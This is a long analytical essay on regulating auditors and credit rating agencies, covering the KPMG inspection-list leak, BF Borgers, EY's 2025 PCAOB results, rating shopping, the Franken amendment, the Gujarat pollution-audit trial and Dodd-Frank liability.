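The PCAOB waits until shortly before an inspection to tell a firm which audits it will examine, so that the firm can't revise the files first. KPMG had a strong reason to want the list earlier, because in 2014 inspectors criticized its audits about twice as often as its competitors', according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*). KPMG then tried to improve its inspection results, in part by hiring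 former PCAOB staff.

One of these recruits, Brian Sweet, gave the confidential list for 2015 to David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, and others at KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, then leaked some of the 2016 selections and the full 2017 list while seeking a job at KPMG. Middendorf and his colleagues had the audits he had leaked for 2016 secretly reviewed again, which let KPMG strengthen the files. They gave the partners on those audits a false reason for the review. The scheme came to light in 2017, after Sweet told a partner that one of her audits was on the list and she reported it.

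KPMG staff revised audit files after the firm had signed its reports, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts and paid the penalty. The same settlement covered cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

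Prosecutors obtained fraud convictions against six people, but none survived. A ruling in another case had held that advance word of a regulator's plans was not government property, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The KPMG case depended on treating the inspection lists as property, so prosecutors dropped it, and a court threw out the last conviction in March 2024. Other penalties remained. The six lost the right to appear before the SEC, and most lost or surrendered their accounting licenses, as Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reported. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an internal ethics tip line, while KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice.

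The case suggests that a law creating an inspector should make it a specific offense to leak or use inspection plans, since general fraud law may not protect those plans. It also shows that inspection results are a poor guide to whether a firm cheated. If the partner had stayed silent, KPMG's better scores would have looked like evidence that inspections had improved its audits.

### Auditors that inspectors could not reach

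For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row.

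In December 2022 the board announced that it had, for the first time, complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which reset the three-year clock. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the law's leverage. The law had that leverage because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, so the same threat would do little against a company with no need to list in the United States.

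The board published its first inspection reports on these firms in May 2023. That November it fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. But access lasts only as long as the Chinese government allows it. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that the PCAOB's new leaders would examine whether access was "robust".

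### The audits that BF Borgers did not do

Investors could find out that Chinese auditors were closed to inspection, but they had no such warning about BF Borgers, a Colorado firm registered with the PCAOB that audited several hundred public companies. The SEC shut it down in May 2024 after finding that the firm had deliberately ignored auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff had copied old audit files, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the firm's clients had to find new auditors.

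The PCAOB inspects firms with that many clients every year, yet the misconduct went on for two and a half years. Inspectors work mainly from the auditor's files, which can be forged to show work that nobody did. Even when inspectors find faults, the firm can keep signing audits unless a disciplinary case stops it, and those cases can be slow.

### An improbable improvement

According to Ho (2025), in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest firms (the Big Four) rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

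George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, argued in September 2026 on CLS Blue Sky Blog that better audits alone could hardly explain the last drop. Extending the earlier trend gives a rate of 14 to 17 percent for 2025, depending on whether the trend starts in 2022 or 2023. Kramer also noted that the Big Four's reports for the previous year all had the same date, while the new ones were dated from May 21 to July 22. The report for Ernst & Young (EY), whose rate had fallen most, came last.

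An audit firm can challenge a draft report before the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Both steps are confidential. Kramer thinks successful challenges are the most plausible reason for the staggered dates, and that they more likely succeeded before the board than the SEC. The board's new chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from its case. He admits that his argument adds one speculation to another. The trend is also weak evidence, since it is based on two or three yearly figures, and Deloitte's rate was only 4 percent in 2020.

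The firms credit their own efforts. EY said its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). According to CFO Dive, EY launched the program in 2024, standardized its audits and cut unnecessary steps. Its generative AI tools arrived too late to affect the 2025 inspections.

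The PCAOB's own account, published in October, also describes the results as an improvement in audit quality, but the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said it was still working to identify the causes (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

### What a test of EY's results can establish

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 18 of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2024 and in 3 of the 64 they reviewed in 2025. If the difference were due to luck alone, each of the 21 deficient audits would have been equally likely to turn up in either year, and we would expect about ten or eleven in each.

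The number of ways exactly *k* of the 21 audits can fall in 2025 is C(64, *k*) × C(64, 21 − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Dividing by C(128, 21), the number of ways to choose 21 audits from all 128, gives the probability of that split. Adding these probabilities for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives about 0.00027, or one chance in 3,600.

Kramer reports a probability of one in 6,000, close to the result of a common approximation. Both figures somewhat overstate the case against luck, because EY was singled out for having the largest drop of the four firms. Multiplying the probability by four to correct for this gives about one in 900, so luck is still a poor explanation.

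The test shows that something changed, but not whether audits improved or the published report left out a larger share of those with serious gaps. The deficiency rate equals the share of inspected audits with serious gaps multiplied by the share of those audits that appear in the report. Suppose that 35 percent of inspected audits had serious gaps in 2024 and the report listed 80 percent of them, for a rate of 28 percent. The rate would fall to about 5 percent in 2025 if only 6 percent of audits had serious gaps and the report still listed 80 percent of them. It would also fall to 5 percent if gaps were as common as before but the report listed only one in seven of those audits. More inspections would make the test more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

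### Auditors or inspectors

EY's result is probably not due to inspectors choosing easier audits. In both years they chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. They found deficiencies in revenue in 1 of the 42 audits where they examined it, compared with 9 of 44 the year before. The audits chosen by risk could still have been easier, even though their number did not change, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

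The timing suggests that the new board did not create most of the improvement. The acting chair, George Botic, said in September 2025 that rates at the six largest firms were falling again. A week later EY forecast a rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). That would be at most six of 64 audits, so EY already expected at least 12 of the 15-audit drop four months before the new members took office. Later intervention could have removed perhaps three more findings, or more if EY's forecast assumed it would win its challenges.

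Inspectors could have become more lenient before then, since the PCAOB was under political pressure for much of 2025. The PCAOB's figures for other firms give some support to this suspicion:

| Audit firms | Part I.A rate, 2024 | Part I.A rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
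| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

EY's investment can't explain why rates also fell sharply at much smaller American firms. A change in the inspectors' standards would affect many firms at once, though some of the groups also contain different firms each year, which could also affect their rates. The rate did not fall at foreign members of the global networks, which is evidence against general leniency but is also hard to reconcile with EY's account of standardizing audits worldwide. Audit regulators around the world reported slightly more findings in 2025, according to the survey covered in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, so the American improvement was not part of a global one.

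Inspectors may also have been unusually strict before rates fell. According to CAalley, audit firms have argued privately that rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors began to penalize minor errors. The firms have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the later fall could be a return to older standards.

Restatements are too rare to show soon whether the inspectors' standard has changed. Only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 at the six largest firms led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. A better check would be for current inspectors to review a sample of the 2024 files again without seeing the earlier findings. If they found far fewer deficiencies in the same files, the standard must have changed. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings and any that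 were left out of the final report. The firms are free to disclose both.

On current evidence, late intervention by the new board can explain only a small part of EY's improvement. How much of the rest came from better audits is still unknown.

### A regulator that depends on the SEC

The PCAOB is funded by a yearly fee on public companies, which protects it from the firms it inspects but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then used its own powers to name new leaders in January 2026, keeping only Botic, a former head of inspections, from the previous board.

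Enforcement had already slowed. In 2025 the PCAOB finalized 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. For 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by about 9 percent, its staff by about 5 percent and its members' pay by roughly half (Ellis 2026). In August the board announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

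Nobody has shown that these changes altered a particular finding. But they give inspectors reason to expect less support in a dispute, and audit firms have noticed. The law firm King & Spalding told clients in July that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The board could also review far fewer audits without asking Congress, because the law requires regular inspections of each firm but sets no minimum number of audits.

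In June, Logothetis said inspectors would shift their main focus to each firm's system of quality control and use reviews of individual audits to check how the system works in practice, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This approach would be based on QC 1000, a standard the board adopted in 2024. It requires a firm to design controls for the risks in its own practice, evaluate them every year and report the result to the board. After firms complained about the cost, the board took up what Logothetis called narrow revisions to the standard.

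A good argument for this approach is that inspectors see only a small share of a large firm's audits, while a fault in the firm's training or staffing can damage all of them. Logothetis pointed to Marcum, which the SEC and the PCAOB accused in 2023 of failures across its practice after it had grown too fast. He also said the board would keep a baseline of traditional file reviews and might open more files in some cases.

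That baseline matters because a system can look sound while producing poor work, as Andersen's did in its last peer review.

The new approach could also leave investors with less information, because Sarbanes-Oxley keeps most criticism of quality control secret, and only Congress can change that rule. If inspectors review fewer files and concentrate on systems, more of their findings will be secret, and outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether a low deficiency rate reflects better audits.

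## Deciding who chooses and pays the rating agency

Nobody rechecks individual credit ratings the way PCAOB inspectors recheck audits. The SEC is not allowed to regulate the substance of ratings (Kane 2020, a speech by an SEC official), so it can't tell an agency that a AAA grade is wrong. Reformers therefore focused on the agency's incentives, and above all on the issuer's power to choose and pay the agency.

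### Two ways a rating becomes too high

A bank that wants to sell a mortgage security can show the deal to several agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the one or two it prefers. Investors can read the published ratings for free, but they usually don't learn what the other agencies would have given.

An agency may inflate its grade to win the work. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models an agency that weighs today's fee against the business it would lose if investors caught it inflating. Inflating ratings is most profitable when many investors take ratings at face value and when the agency is unlikely to be caught. Both conditions are more common in a boom.

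Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently grade a security that deserves an A. Each is equally likely to grade it one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, so each is right on average. The issuer publishes only the highest of the three grades. The chance that no grade is too high is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27. The published grade is therefore too high in 19 cases out of 27, correct in 7 and too low in 1. On average, it is two-thirds of a notch too high.

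The bias grows as the agencies disagree more. If they all grade a simple bond the same way, the issuer gains nothing by shopping. If their errors on a complicated security are three notches instead of one, the average bias rises to two notches. Adding agencies also increases the bias, because the issuer has more grades to pick from. With only two agencies and one-notch errors, the bias in the example would be four-ninths of a notch.

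Changing how agencies are paid would reduce ratings inflation but might not stop issuers from shopping for ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so that an agency's fee no longer depended on whether the issuer liked the rating. An issuer could still pay three agencies and publish only one rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore proposed combining upfront fees with a requirement to publish every rating an agency produces.

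### What happened when the payer changed

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were larger or the issuer's credit was weaker.

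The comparison with Moody's is good evidence that payment affects ratings, because other changes in the bond market should have affected both agencies. It is weaker evidence that S&P's new ratings were less accurate, since its earlier ones may have been too strict.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied Fitch's growing competition with the two larger agencies, Moody's and S&P, from the late 1990s. As Fitch's share of ratings grew, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) attributed this pattern to differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after accounting for these differences. There are plausible theoretical reasons to expect harm from competition among issuer-paid agencies, but the evidence for it is disputed.

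Competition from an agency paid by investors seems to have a different effect. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied S&P's ratings of companies that Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, had begun to rate. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings tracked its credit risk more closely, and investors learned more from S&P's rating changes. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked those that S&P was about to scrutinize more anyway.

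The most telling evidence on the mortgage crisis comes from one rating agency's own calculations. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are layered securities built from bonds or loans, often including mortgage securities. The agency's model estimated how much of each CDO could carry a AAA rating, but the agency often allowed more. The less AAA debt the model supported, the more the agency tended to add. CDOs with larger additions were later downgraded more severely.

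Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, but good judgment should have led to fewer downgrades, not more. An earlier paper by Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that handled new business. Neither result proves that fees caused the errors, but together they suggest that honest ignorance doesn't fully explain them.

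### Why investors might not pay for better ratings

If issuers' money biases ratings, the obvious alternative is to go back to charging investors, but the industry replies that investors have conflicts too. A fund that owns a bond would like a high rating, while one that hopes to buy it cheaply would like a low one. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce told an advisory meeting in February 2020 that every payment model "brings with it its own set of conflicts", according to *Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting* (2020) from the Structured Finance Association (SFA), which represents the companies that create, sell and buy securities backed by loans.

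SFA's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets* (2021) adds that agencies might serve only the largest investors, which can afford to pay. Ratings are also easy to pass on, so many investors would wait for someone else to buy them.

These objections are real, but they don't show that the conflicts are equally harmful. An issuer always wants a high rating, while an agency with many subscribers may have some who want high ratings and others who want low ones, so their pressures partly cancel out. The objections are much stronger where all the paying investors want the same thing, as insurers often do.

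### The Franken amendment

Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed that issuers still pay for ratings but no longer choose the agency. The SEC would create a board, with investors in the majority, to assign an agency to each new structured security, such as a bond backed by mortgages or car loans. The board could use a lottery or a rotation, or give more work to agencies with better records, but could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. It would evaluate the agencies every year on the accuracy of their ratings and the quality of their methods. Issuers could still hire other agencies for additional ratings.

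This would address both biases, because an agency could not win an assignment by promising a high grade and the issuer could not hide the assigned agency's opinion. The Senate adopted the amendment 64 to 35 in May 2010, with support from both parties.

The House and Senate negotiators who wrote the final text of Dodd-Frank replaced the Senate's version with Section 939F, which gave the SEC 24 months to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as it determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest", using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. This wording let the SEC decide whether to act at all, even though it sounds like an order, and the section set no deadline for a rule.

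SEC staff published the study in December 2012. According to Orrick, they considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing data with other agencies, and new ways of paying for ratings. The staff recommended none of these, but asked for more study (Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*, 2012) and proposed a public discussion. The SEC held one on May 14, 2013, with a panel on each option (SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable*).

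The Structured Finance Industry Group, a trade body whose members included issuers, investors and rating agencies, set out the case against assignment in a letter to the SEC (SFIG (2013)). It drew many of its points from the staff's study:

- **The old conflict would survive.** Some investors insist on a particular agency's rating, so issuers would often hire that agency as well and pay twice. The assigned agency would also hope for other work from the issuer.
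- **A new conflict would appear.** An agency might rate too harshly to protect its score with the board, or avoid improving methods that the board already liked.
- **The board would need a rating agency's expertise.** It would have to judge methods and accuracy without rating securities itself, and a mistake could exclude a good agency or keep a bad one.
- **Investors might trust assigned ratings too much.** They could take the board's approval as a government endorsement, when Dodd-Frank was meant to reduce reliance on ratings.
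- **Sales would take longer.** An unfamiliar agency would need time to learn about the issuer and its loans, and the market could turn in the meantime.

The first objection is weaker than it looks. If the issuer also hires its favorite agency, investors can compare that agency's rating with one the issuer didn't choose, and a large gap between them would be a useful warning. The difficulty of scoring the agencies is more serious, because careless ratings look sound until a boom ends, and the board might reward careless agencies for years. A lottery among all competent agencies would avoid most of this problem, but it would give the worst of them as much work as the best.

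The SEC did not adopt a rule. The staff had given the commissioners no recommendation to adopt, the industry opposed the plan, and the statute did not require a decision. In early 2020 a bipartisan group of senators asked the SEC why it had not reshaped the rating business after the crisis, according to Financial Advisor's *Bond Market's Toughest Problems Go Unresolved*. An SEC advisory committee on the bond market was reconsidering assignment at the time, but it also declined to recommend the idea.

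Amy McGarrity, chief investment officer of Colorado's public employees' pension fund, chaired the subcommittee on ratings, and rating agencies did not control that review. She later described the subcommittee's work to Congress (McGarrity 2021). The committee suggested that issuers explain how they chose an agency, that agencies disclose more about their criteria, and that bondholders vote from time to time on whether to keep the agency. SFA supported the first suggestion but called the vote unworkable for structured securities.

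### Sharing the data with agencies that nobody hired

A weaker remedy was already in force. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, other agencies can see the information that an issuer gives to the agency it hires, so that they can publish ratings of their own. An inflated rating would then risk embarrassment. The rule works in four steps:

1. The hired agency lists each structured security it is about to rate on a password-protected website.
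2. The issuer, or the bank arranging the sale, posts everything it gives the hired agency on a website of its own.
3. Another registered agency can get access by certifying to the SEC each year that it will use the data only to determine or monitor ratings.
4. That agency may publish an unsolicited rating, for which the issuer pays nothing.

The fourth step is the weak one because rating a complex security takes skilled work, and an agency that nobody hired has to cover the cost itself. A harsh rating may also annoy an issuer whose business the agency wants. The rule adds a further deterrent by requiring an agency that opens the data on ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. An agency that looked at 50 deals to learn about the market would have to rate five without pay. SFIG wanted to drop this condition and let agencies publish shorter commentaries instead.

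The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, prepared in 2024, estimates that the data-sharing rule takes 61,899 hours of work a year and costs about $14.1 million. That is about $9,500 for each of the roughly 1,480 new securities it covers, although most of the money is spent updating information about older ones. The cost is small for a market of this size. The statement says that sharing data may make it harder to inflate ratings, but it gives no count of unsolicited ratings. The benefit depends on whether the hired agency expects another agency to rate the same security for free, and it has little reason to expect that.

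### A randomized test in Gujarat

No country has run a randomized trial of assigning rating agencies to issuers. The closest test was in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had since 1996 required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

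The old system's rules allowed the regulator to ban auditors that filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

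- **Random assignment.** The plant had to accept the auditor that the researchers picked by chance.
- **Pay from a common pool.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, and none of it came from the plant.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random fifth of readings, without warning and typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
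- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
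| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the independent teams found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some continued.

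Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement in honesty therefore came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to order closed or cut off from power. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water, though both figures depend on strong assumptions.

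The trial can't show which part of the new system caused the results, because every plant under that system received all the parts. The accuracy bonus, which began in the second year, may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. But nobody randomized the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

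Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants choose their own auditors, they can pick lenient ones, however the auditors are paid. Assigned auditors can still collect the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe, if nobody back-checks their work. The trial therefore supports the full package much more than it supports a plan that adopts only one part.

The Franken amendment would have adopted assignment but had no real equivalent of the back-checks, in which an engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later and learn whether the auditor lied. Nobody can measure a bond's chance of default that way, so a second agency can only give another opinion. Financial work also takes longer to learn than a pollution test, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit it better.

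Since March 2015, Gujarat's regulator has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither plants nor officials can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. The earlier trial measured only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

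### The dispute over private ratings

The conflict has since returned in a part of the market where outsiders can't see the ratings. In private credit, companies borrow directly from funds and insurers instead of selling bonds to the public. Many of these loans carry a private letter rating, which can't be widely shared under the agency's contract (SFA, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, 2025). Nearly half of American life insurers' bonds are now privately placed (Rosanes, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, 2026).

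The borrower or its lender typically arranges the rating and wants a high one. The insurer that buys the debt may want a high rating too, because it usually lets the insurer hold less capital against possible losses, so charging the investor instead would do little good. Secrecy also weakens the other checks on the agency, because a rating that few people see can't hurt its reputation much, and competitors can't point out that the rating is too high.

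The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their rules, compared its own credit analysts' grades with private letter ratings of the same investments. The private ratings were notably higher on average, and those from smaller agencies were more likely to differ from the analysts' grades. Insurers held about $350 billion of investments with private letter ratings at the end of 2023.

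The study set off a quarrel between agencies in 2025. Fitch drew attention to the study, and Kroll (KBRA), a smaller competitor with a large private business, called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of trying to win market share. Both agencies had money at stake. The comparison resembles Gujarat's back-checks, except that the NAIC's analysts might be too strict, so a gap alone doesn't show who is wrong.

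In June 2026 another study found that private-credit ratings systematically understate risk, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). Later that month, KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reported that, by KBRA's measure of stability, its private ratings scored 96.1 percent and its public ones 96 percent. These figures do little to rebut the charge of inflation, because a rating that starts too high and stays there still counts as stable. If KBRA's public ratings were also too high, comparing the two would not reveal it. A better test would compare defaults among loans with the same grade from different agencies, but that would require more defaults and access to ratings that the contracts keep private.

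Egan-Jones, the agency in Xia's study, has also moved into private ratings. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register it to rate asset-backed and government securities. The agency said it had applied at clients' request and expected to resolve the SEC's concerns (Egan-Jones (2026)). The decision did not concern its private ratings. But the agency's history shows that an investor-paid business is hard to sustain when issuers and their lenders will pay more.

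The NAIC is tightening its rules for about $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, with new checks on ratings and valuations (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026). In September it defended its supervision in a reply to Senator Warren (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). Life insurers are resisting a related change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026). Checking ratings after they are issued would leave borrowers and lenders free to choose the agency, but a high rating would be worth less to them if the regulator could set it aside.

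## Making rating agencies answerable for errors

Dodd-Frank left issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies, but it tried to make bad ratings more costly for the agencies. Before 2010, investors who sued over a bad rating rarely succeeded, and most suits ended before trial. Agencies argued that ratings were opinions protected by the Constitution as free speech, so an investor had to show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

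Congress declared in Dodd-Frank that rating agencies do a job similar to that of auditors and securities analysts and should face similar oversight and liability.

### New duties and easier lawsuits

The law created four kinds of duty for agencies registered with the SEC:

- **Examinations.** SEC staff must examine every agency at least once a year. The Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in June 2012, does this work.
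- **Internal controls.** Each agency must have controls to ensure that its analysts follow its own methods, and must report on those controls to the SEC every year.
- **Disclosure.** An agency must publish a form with each rating that names the version of the methods it used. It must also publish the history of its ratings, which lets outsiders compare them with later defaults.
- **Separation from sales.** Employees who sell ratings may not help decide them. If an analyst goes to work for an issuer, the agency must review the ratings that the analyst recently gave it.

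The SEC adopted the detailed rules for most of these duties in August 2014, four years after the law passed. The rules also require an agency's board to approve its rating methods, and require the agency to announce any significant error in a method that could change current ratings.

Two other provisions increased the risk of lawsuits. Section 933 lets an investor sue for fraud by alleging that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security, or to verify the facts with someone independent of the issuer. For example, if an agency rated a mortgage security AAA without any reasonable check on the borrowers' incomes, an investor can now sue over the missing check without showing that the analysts disbelieved their own rating. If the court declines to dismiss the suit at the outset, the agency may have to hand over embarrassing internal emails.

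Section 939G of Dodd-Frank repealed SEC Rule 436(g), which had exempted rating agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in the documents an issuer files to sell securities. Investors can sue an expert, such as an auditor, whose work appears in those documents with the expert's consent and proves materially wrong, and they need not show any intent to mislead. Rating agencies had avoided this liability because the rule let issuers quote ratings without the agencies' consent.

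### How the agencies escaped expert liability

The agencies responded by refusing consent. Sellers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave the ratings out of their documents, and the agencies went on publishing them separately. Sellers of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, could not leave them out, because SEC rules required them to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. They could not legally sell without the agencies' consent, so sales stopped.

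SEC staff relented in July 2010, within days of the law's passage. They said in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers that left ratings out of these documents. The staff later extended the letter indefinitely, so the agencies never had to accept the new liability.

The agencies had used their power as gatekeepers to block sales and so resist a law meant to discipline them. They succeeded because the SEC's own rules had made them necessary. The law would have had a better chance of working if the SEC had removed the disclosure requirement before the liability took effect, although issuers could then have avoided the liability by omitting the ratings, as sellers of corporate bonds did.

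### Why liability can make ratings worse

Investors may sue an agency if a bond it rated highly defaults, but hardly anyone sues if a bond it rated poorly is repaid. If the law increases the penalty only for rating bonds too highly, an agency can protect itself by giving lower ratings, without learning anything more about the bonds.

Suppose an agency loses $100,000 in future fees whenever it gives a bond a speculative grade, which is any grade below investment grade. If it gives an investment grade and the bond defaults within a year, lawsuits cost it $10 million. It will choose the speculative grade when the chance of default is above 1 percent, because 1 percent of $10 million is $100,000. If a new law raises the cost of lawsuits to $50 million, the cutoff falls to 0.2 percent. For 100 bonds of three kinds, the ratings change as follows:

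| Chance of default within a year | Number of bonds | Grade when lawsuits cost $10 million | Grade when lawsuits cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | Investment | Investment |
| 0.5% | 30 | Investment | Speculative |
| 4% | 10 | Speculative | Speculative |

The expected number of defaults among investment-grade bonds falls from 0.21 a year to 0.06, so the law seems to have worked. But the number of speculative-grade bonds that survive the year rises from about 10 to about 39, and the average chance of default in that group falls from 4 percent to 1.4 percent, so investors should react less to a speculative grade. If lawsuits cost more than $100 million, the agency would give all 100 bonds the same low grade, and investors would learn nothing from it.

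The example leaves out the benefit Congress hoped for, that liability might make an agency investigate more carefully. The economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor showed in 2011 that liability can have both effects. Which is larger depends partly on whether research costs the agency less than caution. Penalizing errors in both directions would remove the bias. Gujarat's bonus for accurate pollution auditors worked this way, but a rating agency's accuracy takes far longer to measure.

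### Evidence that agencies became too cautious

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the law made ratings more accurate or only lower. They collected 26,625 announcements by Moody's, S&P and Fitch of new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and reaffirmations for bonds issued by American non-financial companies. The announcements dated from January 2006 to May 2012, and 8,019 of them came after the law passed.

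They compared ratings before and after July 2010, adjusting for each company's debt, profits, size and share price volatility. They also counted false warnings, meaning speculative grades on bonds that did not default within a year. They measured how far prices fell when an agency downgraded a company, since investors should react less to a downgrade that contains less information.

To find out why ratings changed, they looked separately at industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and S&P face less competition there and so have more future profit to lose if their reputations suffer.

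| Change after Dodd-Frank | All industries | Industries with the smallest Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price at a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price at a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

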